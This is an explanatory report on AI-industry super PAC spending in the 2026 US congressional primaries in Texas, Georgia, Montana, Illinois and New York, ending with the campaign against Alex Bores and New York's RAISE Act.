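Jones predicted a runoff because so many candidates were running. Gober avoided one with 51.2 percent of the vote. Ben Bius, a real estate developer, came second with 14 percent, followed by Rob Altman, an Army veteran, with 7.5 percent, and Jessica Karlsruher, a lobbyist, with 7.1 percent.

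Another rival's withdrawal may have decided the outcome. Kara King, the mayor of Bee Cave, had raised $230,000 before she suspended her campaign in January and endorsed Gober. She said that "outside forces are supporting a different candidate" and that she did not want a costly fight within the party. King did not name those forces. She may well have meant American Mission, which had been airing ads since December, but the endorsements from Trump and Abbott would have been at least as discouraging.

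King's name stayed on the ballot, and she received 2.9 percent. Gober avoided a runoff by only 1.2 points, so a few more points for King at his expense would have forced one. If American Mission's money did help persuade her to leave, that may have benefited him as much as the ads did. Such influence is hard to measure because it happens before anyone votes.

In November, Gober won by 53.8 percent to 46.2, a much narrower result than the district's vote for Trump had suggested.

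### Jessica Steinmann, Tom Sell and Jace Yarbrough

American Mission spent $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, who was running for Luttrell's seat in the Eighth District, north of Houston. She had been a Justice Department official and then director of litigation at the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump research group. Cruz, who had led the push for preemption in the Senate, endorsed her as well as Gober, and said he had worked with her for over a decade (the Ted Cruz campaign's *Sen. Cruz Endorses Jessica Steinmann for TX-08*).

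Steinmann was more open about AI than Gober. Her website had sections on AI and cryptocurrency and called for fewer regulations so the United States could stay ahead of China in AI. American Mission's television ad reduced this to a promise to "promote and advance American innovation," alongside support for the police and a lower cost of living.

Steinmann won 68 percent of the vote. Brett Jensen, who had already withdrawn, came second with 12.6 percent, and Nick Tran, a businessman, got 12.2 percent. Steinmann's campaign had raised $1.4 million by mid-February, and Tran's had spent less than $200,000. She very probably didn't need the super PAC's help. American Mission may have wanted to make sure she avoided a runoff in a field of six, or to begin a good relationship with someone who was likely to be in Congress for years.

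Tom Sell's race in the Nineteenth District looked less one-sided. American Mission spent $578,986 on him, all of it after the first round, in which he led Abraham Enriquez by 40 percent to 19, according to Ballotpedia's *Abraham Enriquez (R) and Tom Sell (R) are running* (2026). Sell, a businessman and agricultural consultant, had the support of several House leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise. Enriquez had the support of Governor Abbott and Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who called him "the true America First conservative in this race," The Texas Tribune reported.

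Trump endorsed neither man, although he had carried the district by 52 points, his largest margin in the state, and Enriquez had made support for him a central part of his campaign. Fox News described Enriquez as a "populist, MAGA-style candidate." American Mission had promoted Gober as a MAGA warrior, but it now supported the candidate with closer ties to the party's leaders in Washington. Those leaders could influence whether a preemption bill reached the House floor, so the network had a good reason to side with them.

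Sell won the runoff easily. He received only about 800 more votes than in March, while Enriquez gained roughly 3,000. Turnout fell by more than a third, so keeping his vote steady was an achievement, and American Mission's ads and text messages may have helped bring his supporters back. But the ads and messages don't seem to have won over many people who had voted for someone else. The super PAC spent nothing more after the first weeks of the runoff, which suggests it was not worried about the result.

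In the 32nd District, American Mission spent $129,367 on Jace Yarbrough, a conservative lawyer. The redrawn district stretched from Dallas into East Texas, and Julie Johnson, the Democrat who represented the old one, had decided to run elsewhere. Yarbrough finished well ahead in March and became the nominee when Ryan Binkley, his runoff opponent, dropped out.

Transformer records all the spending on Yarbrough as runoff spending, so American Mission had evidently begun spending on the runoff before it learned that there wouldn't be one. The money might have encouraged Binkley to withdraw, although finishing a distant second was reason enough.

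Yarbrough wanted to make it easier for fossil fuel companies to get permits, partly to power AI, and told The Texas Tribune that China would gain the advantage if Americans "tie our own hands on energy." Easing permits was popular among Texas Republicans for reasons that had little to do with AI. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the newspaper that the AI super PACs were trying to elect "kindred spirits" rather than win over candidates who disagreed with them. Steinmann and Yarbrough fit that description, since both had made competition with China over AI part of their platforms.

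### Public First's candidates

Public First's super PACs supported two Republicans and a Democrat in Texas. By mid-March, American Mission had spent about 70 percent of the $2.8 million that AI super PACs had put into the state's congressional races, but by the end of the runoffs Public First had spent roughly $2.6 million, about $650,000 more than American Mission.

The table shows the support each candidate received over the whole cycle, according to Transformer.

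| Candidate | District | Super PAC | Support | Nomination | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | 10th | American Mission | $747,550 | Won in March with 51.2% | Won |
| Tom Sell (R) | 19th | American Mission | $578,986 | Won runoff with 64.3% | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | 8th | American Mission | $511,025 | Won in March with 68.0% | Won |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | 32nd | American Mission | $129,367 | Won when his opponent withdrew | Won |
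| Carlos De La Cruz (R) | 35th | Defending Our Values | $1.49 million | Reached runoff | Democrat won the seat |
| Alex Mealer (R) | 9th | Defending Our Values | $904,612 | Won runoff with 68.3% | Lost |
| Colin Allred (D) | 33rd | Jobs and Democracy | $399,676 | Won runoff | Won |

These totals don't include a Meta-backed PAC that belonged to neither network. It spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices such as comptroller and seats in the legislature.

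In Texas, Public First spent more on Carlos De La Cruz, the brother of a Republican congresswoman, than on any other candidate. Defending Our Values spent almost $480,000 on him before the March primary and about $1 million more before the runoff, twice what American Mission spent on Gober. De La Cruz supported AI development and investment in energy, but wanted better security at AI laboratories and stronger controls on exports of advanced chips. A Democrat won the San Antonio seat in November.

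Alex Mealer, an Army veteran and energy executive, ran in the Ninth District, a redrawn seat in and around eastern Houston. Her main rival was Briscoe Cain, a state representative with Abbott's endorsement. *Briscoe Cain, Alex Mealer lead crowded pack* (Birenbaum, 2026) described them as the front-runners in early February. Fox News reported that Trump endorsed Mealer shortly before the first round. She led Cain 35.8 percent to 31.2 percent in March and then won more than two-thirds of the vote in the runoff.

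Defending Our Values spent $636,325 supporting Mealer and $98,042 opposing Cain during the primary campaign. Leading the Future did not attack any Republican in the 2026 cycle, so Public First was more willing to antagonize members of the party. It spent nearly $270,000 more on Mealer after the primary. Forecasters expected her to win in November, but she lost by 15 points in a district that Trump had carried with 59.5 percent in 2024.

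Mealer's views on AI were close to Leading the Future's. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" with safeguards that allowed for innovation, and that she hoped to help write Trump's AI framework into law. Leading the Future's nonprofit also supported that framework, which would override state laws, whereas Public First Action wanted to preserve state authority. Public First Action's network may have expected Mealer to press for stronger safeguards within a national law, or decided that no Republican who could win this primary would oppose Trump's plan. A voter who knew that a pro-regulation group supported her could easily have guessed wrong about her position on overriding state laws.

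Colin Allred's position was much clearer. He wanted a federal AI framework that would not preempt state rules. Allred, a former congressman from Dallas, was running in the 33rd District against Julie Johnson, the Democrat who had succeeded him in the House.

His campaign website also had an AI chatbot, built on Anthropic's Claude and presented as his six-month-old puppy, that answered questions about his policies and how to vote. Johnson accused the chatbot of spreading misinformation about his record and endorsements. She too had called on Congress to regulate AI, so Public First was taking sides between two Democrats who both wanted AI regulation.

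Allred won the runoff and then the seat. He was the only one of Public First's three Texas candidates to reach Congress, and the network gave him less than half as much support as it gave either of the Republicans.

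## Later Republican primaries, from Georgia, Montana and Iowa to the Senate

In April 2026 Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for broadcast, cable and digital ads and direct mail supporting three Republicans running for open House seats: Jim Kingston in Georgia, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Zac Moffatt, one of the network's two leaders, told Fox News that recent wins had allowed it to "expand our footprint." McGowan had no primary opponent, although Fox News reported that all three men did and that outside money could prove decisive.

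By late October American Mission had spent about $1.65 million on the three, according to totals from Sledge. That was slightly more than the pledge, but the split was very uneven.

| Candidate | District | Trump's position on April 6 | Primary opposition | American Mission's spending | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Kingston | Georgia's First | No endorsement yet | Contested, majority needed | $960,000 | Won outright on May 19 |
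| Aaron Flint | Montana's First | Endorsed Flint | Three rivals | $590,000 | Won on June 2 with 50.1% |
| Chris McGowan | Iowa's Fourth | Endorsed McGowan | None | $103,000 | Unopposed on June 2 |

The most likely explanation is that the network spent the most where the primary was most in doubt. Kingston still lacked Trump's endorsement in early April, and Georgia holds a runoff if nobody wins a majority. Flint had Trump's endorsement and needed only to finish first, while McGowan needed no help to win the primary.

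### Kingston, Flint and McGowan

Kingston was a strong candidate. The son of a former congressman, he was running for the seat that Buddy Carter was leaving to run for the Senate. In July 2025 his campaign told supporters that it had raised $869,705 in its first three weeks and was well ahead of the field, according to Ground News' *Kingston is Lapping the Field in GA-1*. Prominent conservatives also backed him. Club for Growth, which supports candidates who favor lower taxes and less regulation, endorsed him a week before the network's pledge. Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, campaigned for him in Savannah, according to The Current GA's *Top Republican stumps for Kingston* (2026).

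American Mission reported all of its spending on Kingston in a single filing in April. As of late October, it had spent more on him than on any other Republican running for the House. Trump endorsed Kingston before the primary, and Club for Growth made an ad about the endorsement. Club for Growth (2026) said that it and its affiliates had spent more than $275,000 in the race.

In Montana, Flint's main rival was Christi Jacobsen, the secretary of state. Her office's official count, the *2026 Statewide Primary Election Canvass* (2026), gave Flint 41,170 votes, Jacobsen 18,877, Al Olszewski 16,686 and Ray Curtis 5,479. More than 11,000 voters would have had to switch from Flint to Jacobsen for her to win. American Mission's ads and mail could have moved some voters, but probably not that many.

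Trump repeated his endorsement of Flint the night before the vote. Flint said the speed of his victory showed the value of support from Trump and from Ryan Zinke, the departing incumbent (Drew, 2026, *Flint wins GOP nomination for western Montana's US House seat*). Flint lost in November.

*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an anonymous site that logged committee filings, raised its total for Flint from $590,000 to $877,000 in late May. In mid-June, it added $286,000 for Kurt Alme, a Senate candidate in the same state, more than two weeks after his primary. That amount nearly matches the earlier increase for Flint, so the site had probably first assigned Alme's money to Flint. Sledge's later totals of $590,000 for Flint and $286,000 for Alme fit this explanation.

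McGowan was running in Iowa because the incumbent, Randy Feenstra, had entered the race for governor, where he lost the primary. KLEM's *Local candidates McGowan, Dawson to compete for Iowa’s 4th congressional district* (2026) confirms that McGowan was unopposed for the Republican nomination. House Speaker Mike Johnson endorsed him in February, according to the McGowan for Iowa (2026) website.

The anonymous tracker had recorded no spending on McGowan by June 22, almost three weeks after the primary. American Mission therefore seems to have spent its $103,000 on his general election campaign against the Democrat Dave Dawson. McGowan won the seat. If the tracker was complete, the network put about $1.55 million into the two contested primaries and nothing into the third, although it had presented the pledge as help for Republicans in primaries.

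### Clay Fuller and Houston Gaines

American Mission was already active in Georgia when it pledged to support Kingston. In March it had entered the special election to replace Marjorie Taylor Greene in the Fourteenth District. The first round led to a runoff between Clay Fuller, a Republican, and Shawn Harris, a Democrat.

The network announced a $500,000 ad campaign for Fuller. The ad's message was "Trump endorsed, Georgia proud," the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported. American Mission paid $436,580 on March 20 and $250,000 on March 31, according to Transformer, which also reports that Fuller won. The two payments totaled over a third more than the network had announced.

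Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch* lists this money under the Republican primary, but American Mission marked it as special election spending in its filing. Fuller's opponent in that election was a Democrat, so the network was helping Republicans keep a House seat rather than choosing among members of one party, as it did in most of its spring races. Fuller had to run again in the regular May primary to seek a full term, and American Mission spent nothing more on him.

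Houston Gaines ran in an ordinary Republican primary in the Tenth District with Trump's endorsement, and American Mission spent $261,555 on him from late April. Gaines and Kingston both won without a runoff on May 19. Over the cycle, American Mission spent $1.9 million on its three Georgia candidates, almost as much as it spent on four candidates in the Texas primaries and runoffs. Public First's Republican arm avoided those Georgia districts and spent $501,839 on John Cowan in the Eleventh.

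### The Senate primaries

The network had good reason to want allies in the Senate, where 99 members had voted to remove preemption from the 2025 budget bill. Senate campaigns cost more than House campaigns because candidates have to reach a whole state. American Mission still spent less on most of its Senate candidates than it had spent on Kingston.

Its first large expenditure in a Senate primary was in Kentucky, where Representative Andy Barr was running with Trump's endorsement. By mid-May, American Mission had spent $676,000 on mail, text messages and other advertising. Barr beat Daniel Cameron 64 percent to 28 percent on May 19.

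Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reported that the network had committed $750,000 to Barr and would keep supporting him through the general election. But its total for him was still $676,000 in late October, so its continued support involved very little new spending that the super PAC had to report.

In late May the network pledged another $2 million for Senate candidates in Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma, including $1.5 million that it would spend immediately. A Fox News report carried by the radio station WFMD named the candidates as Julia Letlow, Kurt Alme and Kevin Hern. Trump supported all three.

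Letlow, a member of the House, faced the most serious opposition. Senator Bill Cassidy, whom Trump wanted to defeat, had finished third in the Republican primary, leaving Letlow, the favorite, and the state treasurer, John Fleming, in a June 27 runoff. American Mission spent $467,000 on her by mid-June, then $111,136 on June 18 and $88,913 on June 25, Citation Needed shows. The network kept supporting her after the runoff, and its total for her rose from $667,000 in late October to more than $985,000 by the end of the cycle.

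Alme's primary was much less competitive. Steve Daines, the incumbent, had withdrawn minutes before the filing deadline, which left other Republicans almost no time to enter. He endorsed Alme, who had just resigned as US attorney. Alme's two opponents were Lee Calhoun, a mechanical engineer, and Charles Walking Child. Alme had about 77 percent of the early count, and the Associated Press called his race faster than any other contested federal primary in the state, according to *Republican Kurt Alme cruises to Senate primary win* (Hansen and Drew, 2026).

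American Mission's $286,000 can't have made much difference to that result. It may have been more useful as early advertising for November, when Alme faced a Democrat, Alani Bankhead, and an independent, Seth Bodnar of the University of Montana (NTD's *Kurt Alme Wins GOP Senate Primary in Montana* (2026)). The network had said it wanted its candidates "defined early."

In Oklahoma, Hern was running for the seat that Markwayne Mullin had left to become secretary of homeland security. Hern was the clear favorite in the June 16 primary, and both AI networks supported him. Public First's Defending Our Values spent $808,000 on him in May, nearly all of it on television. American Mission spent $220,617 in June and another $252,901 on July 2 for the general election.

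Groups on both sides of the AI dispute backed Hern, so his success gives no indication of which AI policy Oklahoma Republicans preferred. Either at least one of the networks misjudged him, or both cared more about access to a likely senator than about his exact position.

American Mission spent $330,085 in Alabama, which was not part of the $2 million pledge, on Representative Barry Moore. He had reached a runoff for the Senate seat Tommy Tuberville was leaving to run for governor. Early polls had generally put Moore behind Steve Marshall, the state's attorney general, according to Particle's *Crypto Super PAC Fairshake Puts $5 Million Behind Barry Moore*. Moore won the runoff with about 56 percent. Later in the summer, American Mission spent $333,254 on Harriet Hageman in Wyoming's Senate primary.

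### California and Washington

Along with the Senate pledge, the network announced $750,000 for two House candidates, Representative Jay Obernolte of California and Amanda McKinney of Washington. Both states put candidates from all parties on one primary ballot, and the top two advance to the general election. Primaries there are therefore less decisive than in Georgia or Texas, and in a heavily Republican district two Republicans may face each other again in November.

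The network spent $259,000 on Obernolte, an incumbent, and described its support as standing behind "proven legislative champions." McKinney was running for Dan Newhouse's open seat in central Washington. American Mission spent $564,000 on her in June, before the August 4 primary, and had spent $779,000 by late October. As in the April pledge, most of the money went to a candidate for an open seat.

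American Mission also entered Arizona's First District, where it reported $616,448 in spending for Jay Feely on one day in June. That was more than it spent on Flint, who had been included in a widely reported pledge.

### Pledges compared with spending

The network's individual announcements were unreliable guides to what it would spend. Taken together, they were remarkably accurate.

| Announced in 2026 | Candidates | Pledge | Spending by late October |
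|---|---|---|---|
| March | Fuller | $500,000 | $687,000 |
| April 6 | Kingston, Flint, McGowan | $1,500,000 | $1,653,000 |
| By May 22 | Barr | $750,000 | $676,000 |
| Late May | Letlow, Alme, Hern | $2,000,000 | $1,426,000 |
| Late May | Obernolte, McKinney | $750,000 | $1,038,000 |
| Total | | $5,500,000 | $5,480,000 |

The shortfall on the $2 million Senate pledge shrank in the final days, when the network spent at least $318,000 more on Letlow. The totals match closely partly by luck, because the network spent more than it had announced on some candidates and less on others. Still, these announcements were much closer to the filings than its fundraising claims had been, so an opponent had good reason to believe the network when it said it would spend half a million dollars in a race.

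### The same candidates as Fairshake

Fairshake supported many of the same Republicans through its committee Defend American Jobs. It usually spent much more in Senate races. Coin Insider's *Crypto PACs Spend $7.2M Across Five States* reported that Defend American Jobs had spent over $3.5 million on Barr, at least five times as much as American Mission. In Alabama, the committee had spent $4.83 million on Moore's runoff alone, according to its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for June. ZippFeed's *Fairshake PAC hits 6-0 in 2026 crypto-friendly primary wins* puts Fairshake's total for Moore at more than $12 million.

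The table compares American Mission's spending with that of crypto committees. For the three Georgia candidates, the crypto figure is Citation Needed's total for each race minus American Mission's spending. This estimate should be close, because the tracker covers AI and crypto committees and shows no other AI committee in those districts.

| Candidate | Office | American Mission | Crypto committees | American Mission's share |
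|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jim Kingston | House | $960,428 | About $440,000 | 69% |
| Amanda McKinney | House | $779,000 | At least $441,577 | At most 64% |
| Clay Fuller | House | $686,580 | About $410,000 | 62% |
| Houston Gaines | House | $261,555 | About $710,000 | 27% |
| Kevin Hern (primary) | Senate | $220,617 | $735,613 | 23% |
| Andy Barr | Senate | $676,000 | Over $3.5 million | At most 16% |
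| Barry Moore (runoff) | Senate | $330,085 | $4.83 million | 6% |

American Mission was the larger spender in three of the four House races but played a minor role in the Senate races. The row for Hern overstates its role, since including Public First's $808,000 would reduce its share to about an eighth. If outside money rescued Moore after his weak early polls, most of the credit would belong to Fairshake, because American Mission didn't start spending until the runoff.

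A group's share of spending doesn't measure its influence. The first ad a voter sees may matter more than the twentieth, and mail may reach people who ignore television. Even with good data on these differences, separating the groups' effects would be hard because they often told voters the same thing. American Mission's ad for Fuller promoted Trump's endorsement. Fairshake planned to do the same for Moore, and Club for Growth did it for Kingston. A voter persuaded by the endorsement might have heard about it from any of these groups, or from Trump himself.

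Trump's support is the larger obstacle to crediting the AI network. He had endorsed Kingston, Flint, McGowan, Fuller, Gaines, Barr, Letlow, Alme, Hern and Moore before the contests in which American Mission backed them were decided. Axios noted in May that the network had done better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. A group could have built an excellent record in the 2026 Republican primaries by mostly supporting Trump's choices, without changing any result.

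The overlap with Fairshake may have been deliberate, since the two networks shared major donors and Vlasto had worked for both. On June 10, American Mission and Defend American Jobs both reported new advertising for Hern that week. Super PACs can legally plan together, since the ban on coordination concerns their dealings with campaigns and parties. But Oklahoma's primary was only days away, so they could easily have chosen the same week independently.

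Crypto donors did not always agree on a candidate. Fellowship PAC, which is separate from Fairshake, spent $350,000 each on Letlow and Moore and $300,000 on Fuller, according to Follow the Crypto (2026). But in Kentucky it spent $850,000 supporting Nate Morris, one of Barr's rivals for the Senate nomination.

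## Illinois and other Democratic primaries

American Mission could usually follow Trump's endorsement when it chose a Republican. Think Big had no equivalent endorsement to follow in Democratic primaries, where its donors were also a liability. The Chicago Sun-Times article *As artificial intelligence PAC supports Jesse Jackson Jr., his campaign welcomes AI* (2026) reported that Marc Andreessen advised Trump on technology and that Joe Lonsdale had co-founded Palantir, which was helping the administration deport people. Think Big needed Democrats who were open to a single national framework for AI and could win despite its donors' ties to the administration.

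By late May, Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million, including money for attacks on Alex Bores in New York. That made it the fourth-largest outside spender in House primaries, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers*.

The first Democrats Leading the Future supported were Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, two former members of Congress trying to regain their old seats in Illinois. In mid-February, Think Big reported spending $1,111,136.12 on digital advertising for each of them. The identical sums suggest that it split a budget evenly between them rather than working out what each race required.

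### Three interests in the same primaries

Illinois held its primaries on March 17, 2026. Four House seats in the Chicago area were open, and Inside Elections' *Illinois Primary Results* rated all four Solid Democratic. By March 12, super PACs had reported spending more than $31.4 million on these four races, according to WBEZ's *Cryptocurrency, AI join in $31 million super PAC blitz* (2026).

About $20.5 million of that came from committees tied to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a lobbying organization that opposes strict human-rights conditions on US military aid to Israel. Think Big's $2.5 million was about 8 percent of the total. It would have stood out much more in 2022, when the winners of two open Chicago seats received $1.1 million and $1.5 million in super PAC support.

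| District | Think Big | AIPAC-aligned groups | Fairshake's network | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | $1.4 million for Jackson | $4.4 million for Donna Miller | $817,000 against Robert Peters | Miller |
| 7th | None | About $5 million, mostly for Melissa Conyears-Ervin | $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford | Ford |
| 8th | $1.1 million for Bean | About $4 million for Bean | $557,000 for Bean | Bean |
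| 9th | None | About $7 million for Laura Fine and against her rivals | None | Daniel Biss |

Fairshake also spent about $10 million against Juliana Stratton, who won the Democratic nomination for the Senate. *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026) reported that the two industries had "spent big and lost often," though most of the losses were Fairshake's. Think Big supported one winner and one loser, and it spent nothing against Ford, although he had backed state regulation of AI.

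Meta's state committee, Making Our Tomorrow, did worse. It spent about $750,000 on four candidates for the state legislature, and only one won, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*.

### Jesse Jackson Jr. in the Second District

Jackson had spent 17 years representing the district, which runs from Chicago's South Side to rural areas south of the city. He resigned during an investigation into his use of campaign funds, pleaded guilty in 2013 and received a 30-month prison sentence.

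The Sun-Times reported that Think Big supported Jackson because he had publicly endorsed AI and had no record of opposing it. Two of his rivals, state senators Robert Peters and Willie Preston, had voted to regulate AI, and Peters co-chaired a state task force on it. Jackson's spokesman, John Digles, told The American Prospect (2026) that underserved communities "must not miss another economic shift." Jackson wanted the district's trade schools to teach AI and its hospitals to have it.

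Jackson's campaign also used AI in a two-minute ad, to help former congressman Bobby Rush speak after cancer treatment damaged his vocal cords. Few of the network's other candidates were as open about AI. The campaign said it had discussed the ad before Think Big began supporting Jackson.

The winner, Cook County Commissioner Donna Miller, wanted the country to stay "ahead of the curve" on AI and supported "thoughtful federal regulation," positions that would have met Leading the Future's stated test. Jackson's defeat was therefore a smaller setback for the network than a victory for Peters would have been.

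Jackson's campaign had raised $288,250 by late February. Think Big eventually spent $1,430,036 on him, about five times that amount, according to Citation Needed's *Illinois*. But Miller's campaign had raised nearly $2 million, and Affordable Chicago Now, an AIPAC-aligned committee, spent another $4.4 million supporting her.

Miller won with 40.4 percent of the vote, ahead of Jackson with 28.9 percent and Peters with 12.4 percent. Jackson had led Miller 24 percent to 9 percent in an early December poll by a Democratic firm, with 45 percent undecided.

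Weigel (2026), in *Big-spending Democratic PACs see mixed results in Illinois*, wrote that Miller benefited greatly from running against Jackson because voters had not forgiven his conviction. The poll fits that explanation. Most voters probably knew Jackson's name already, so those still undecided in December may have been looking for someone else. Duong notes that Think Big's ads highlighted Jackson's past vote for the Affordable Care Act. Those ads were unlikely to settle doubts about his honesty. Miller had more to gain from advertising because fewer people had made up their minds about her.

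It's unclear whom Fairshake helped by attacking Peters. Some of the voters he lost may have gone to Miller, which would have hurt the candidate backed by a network that shared major donors with Fairshake. IPM Newsroom doubted that the attacks had much effect, because Peters finished far behind.

The two AI networks did not oppose each other in Illinois. Brown also reported that Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, had spent about $1 million against Jackson, but that appears to be wrong. The committee amended its filing to report no spending against him, and Transformer records none by any AI super PAC.

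### Melissa Bean in the Eighth District

Bean represented the Eighth District, in the suburbs west and northwest of Chicago, from 2005 to 2011 and then spent more than a decade in banking. She said little about AI beyond calling it a "powerful tool" on her website. Neither she nor Think Big answered WBEZ's questions about the support.

Her record in Congress may explain more. During the debate on financial reform after the 2008 crisis, she proposed an amendment to give federal bank regulators much wider power to override state consumer protection laws, according to The American Prospect (2026). A compromise version made it into the bill. Because she had supported federal preemption in banking, the network had some reason to think she would be open to preempting state AI laws.

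Bean's main opponent was Junaid Ahmed, a technology entrepreneur backed by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. Bean raised $1.76 million and Ahmed $1.6 million, according to Citation Needed. Outside groups spent $6.62 million supporting Bean and $109,000 supporting Ahmed.

| Group supporting Bean | Interest | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect Chicago Women | AIPAC-aligned | About $4.0 million | 60% |
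| Think Big | AI | $1,138,421 | 17% |
| New Democrat Majority | Centrist Democrats | $935,000 | 14% |
| Protect Progress | Cryptocurrency (Fairshake's network) | $557,000 | 8% |
| Total | | $6.62 million | |

The figures for the three groups other than Think Big come from Roll Call's *Melissa Bean likely heading back to Congress after Illinois primary win* (2026). Outside groups also spent $664,000 attacking Ahmed and about $60,000 attacking Bean.

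Much of the advertising presented Bean as a defender of the Affordable Care Act. Think Big highlighted her vote for it, and her own mailings called her an "architect of Obamacare." The mailings exaggerated her role, since she had hesitated for a long time before supporting the law.

Bean won with 32 percent of the vote to Ahmed's 27. The Daily Herald reported that she led by 3,460 votes with an estimated 93 percent of ballots counted. Yasmeen Bankole and Kevin Morrison, two of the other six candidates, each received more votes than that margin.

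This race was much closer than the one in the Second District, and nearly $7 million in support may well have affected the result. It is harder to tell how much difference Think Big's share, a sixth of the total, made. Frank Calabrese, who tracked super PAC spending in the Chicago races, told Jewish Insider (2026) in February that "everyone agrees the favorite is Melissa Bean." He expected her more liberal rivals to split the vote to her benefit, which is roughly what happened.

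### New York, Utah, New Jersey and Massachusetts

Illinois accounted for about a quarter of the $10.6 million that Think Big spent supporting Democrats over the cycle. Most of the candidates it later supported were sitting members of Congress, who were safer choices than Jackson.

Think Big spent $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres of the Bronx, and two crypto committees brought the total to $2.8 million. *The endorsed*, a page by Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future, describes Torres as an outspoken opponent of AI safety legislation, so he was a more natural ally than many of the Democrats Leading the Future endorsed. He beat Michael Blake and Jose Vega in the June 23 primary.

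The network spent $985,500 on Joseph Morelle, another New York incumbent, and $1.1 million on Ben McAdams, who was running for Utah's First District. Like Bean and Jackson, McAdams was a former member of Congress trying to return.

Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* shows no Think Big spending on Torres, Morelle or McAdams between mid-June and early July. Think Big would probably have kept advertising for Torres until the vote if it had thought he was in danger of losing. The page does show about $36,000 of mail for Yvette Clarke eight days before her primary. Clarke, a Brooklyn Democrat, had organized against preemption.

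Neither Rob Menendez, an incumbent from New Jersey, nor Dan Koh, a non-incumbent who ran in Massachusetts, is among the eight candidates on whom the network spent the most. Any spending on either was therefore below the $985,500 spent on Morelle.

### Did the network do better with Republicans?

In May, Axios wrote that Leading the Future had been more successful in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones, which was true of the results up to then. Axios listed six Republican wins, in Texas, North Carolina, Georgia and Kentucky, and no losses. Among Democrats, Bean and Val Hoyle of Oregon had won and Jackson had lost.

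Jackson's loss accounted for the whole difference. The gap looks larger in dollars because Think Big had spent almost exactly as much on Jackson as on Bean and Hoyle combined. About half of its money for the three went to a losing candidate, compared with none of the money for the six Republicans.

The comparison soon went out of date. In early July, CNBC counted 25 primary winners among 28 candidates, so at most three had lost across both parties, including Jackson. Bores had also lost by then, and Think Big had spent more to achieve that result than any other.

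Distrust of the donors is the most obvious explanation for the early gap. Axios noted that this kind of spending seemed to carry less stigma among Republicans. In Kentucky, Representative Thomas Massie attacked the pro-Israel groups trying to unseat him and still lost. In Illinois's Ninth District, by contrast, Daniel Biss badly damaged Laura Fine by pointing out that she took money from Trump donors.

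This doesn't explain Jackson's defeat very well. Peters criticized AIPAC, crypto and AI money throughout the campaign and finished a distant third, while Miller won with three times as much outside support as Jackson. In the Eighth District, Ahmed also campaigned against the outside money and lost. Shortly before the vote, Usamah Andrabi of Justice Democrats, a progressive group that supported Ahmed, told The American Prospect that Think Big and the other groups wanted to take advantage of the district's shortage of local media. With more local coverage, he said, voters might have learned who was funding the groups.

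Marc Veasey, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told Axios that candidates liked to campaign against these groups, but that he didn't "think that many people are ... moved by it."

Republicans may also like AI more. A poll for the network in May found that 60 percent of Republican voters expected AI to have a positive effect, compared with 52 percent of all respondents. But the ads for Jackson and Bean were about health care, so voters' opinions of AI would have mattered only if something else had linked the candidates to the industry. Jackson's enthusiasm for AI might have linked him to it, though his criminal conviction was a much bigger problem. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told Brown that people were wary of the technology but "don't know what to think yet."

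The choice of candidates explains more than either of these. Nearly all the Republicans were front-runners, had Trump's support, or both. Jackson had name recognition but very little money, and he had a criminal record that opponents could all mention. He also faced a well-funded rival, whereas in the Eighth District the candidate Think Big supported also had AIPAC-aligned money. That money didn't guarantee victory, since candidates with even more of it lost in the Seventh and Ninth.

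White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows why a win rate can mislead. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. By the same reasoning, Torres's victory is weaker evidence of Think Big's strength in Democratic primaries than the two Illinois races, of which Think Big won one and lost one.

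## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York

Think Big's most expensive race was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th Congressional District, the only contest in which the network spent money to defeat a candidate. It spent about $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored one of the country's first AI safety laws. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, spent more than that to support him. On June 23, 2026, Bores lost by about four points to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, who had co-sponsored the same law.

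The 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan, from 14th Street to the northern end of Central Park, and has the highest income per person of any district in the country. It is a very safe Democratic seat. Jerrold Nadler, who had served in Congress since the 1990s, was retiring, and eight Democrats ran to replace him. They included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a lawyer and prominent critic of Trump.

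### The RAISE Act

Bores, who was 35, had worked as a computer engineer at Palantir before he represented part of Manhattan's East Side in the Assembly. His bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, passed the legislature in June 2025. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train their most advanced models. These companies would have to publish a safety plan and report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill would also bar them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

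Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to the RAISE Act before signing it in December. The final version drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and is much closer to the law California passed that September. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and keeps the 72-hour deadline, but caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

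Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) reported in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future's public objection was that Congress should take the lead on AI regulation. Think Big made the same argument to voters in its "chaotic patchwork" ad.

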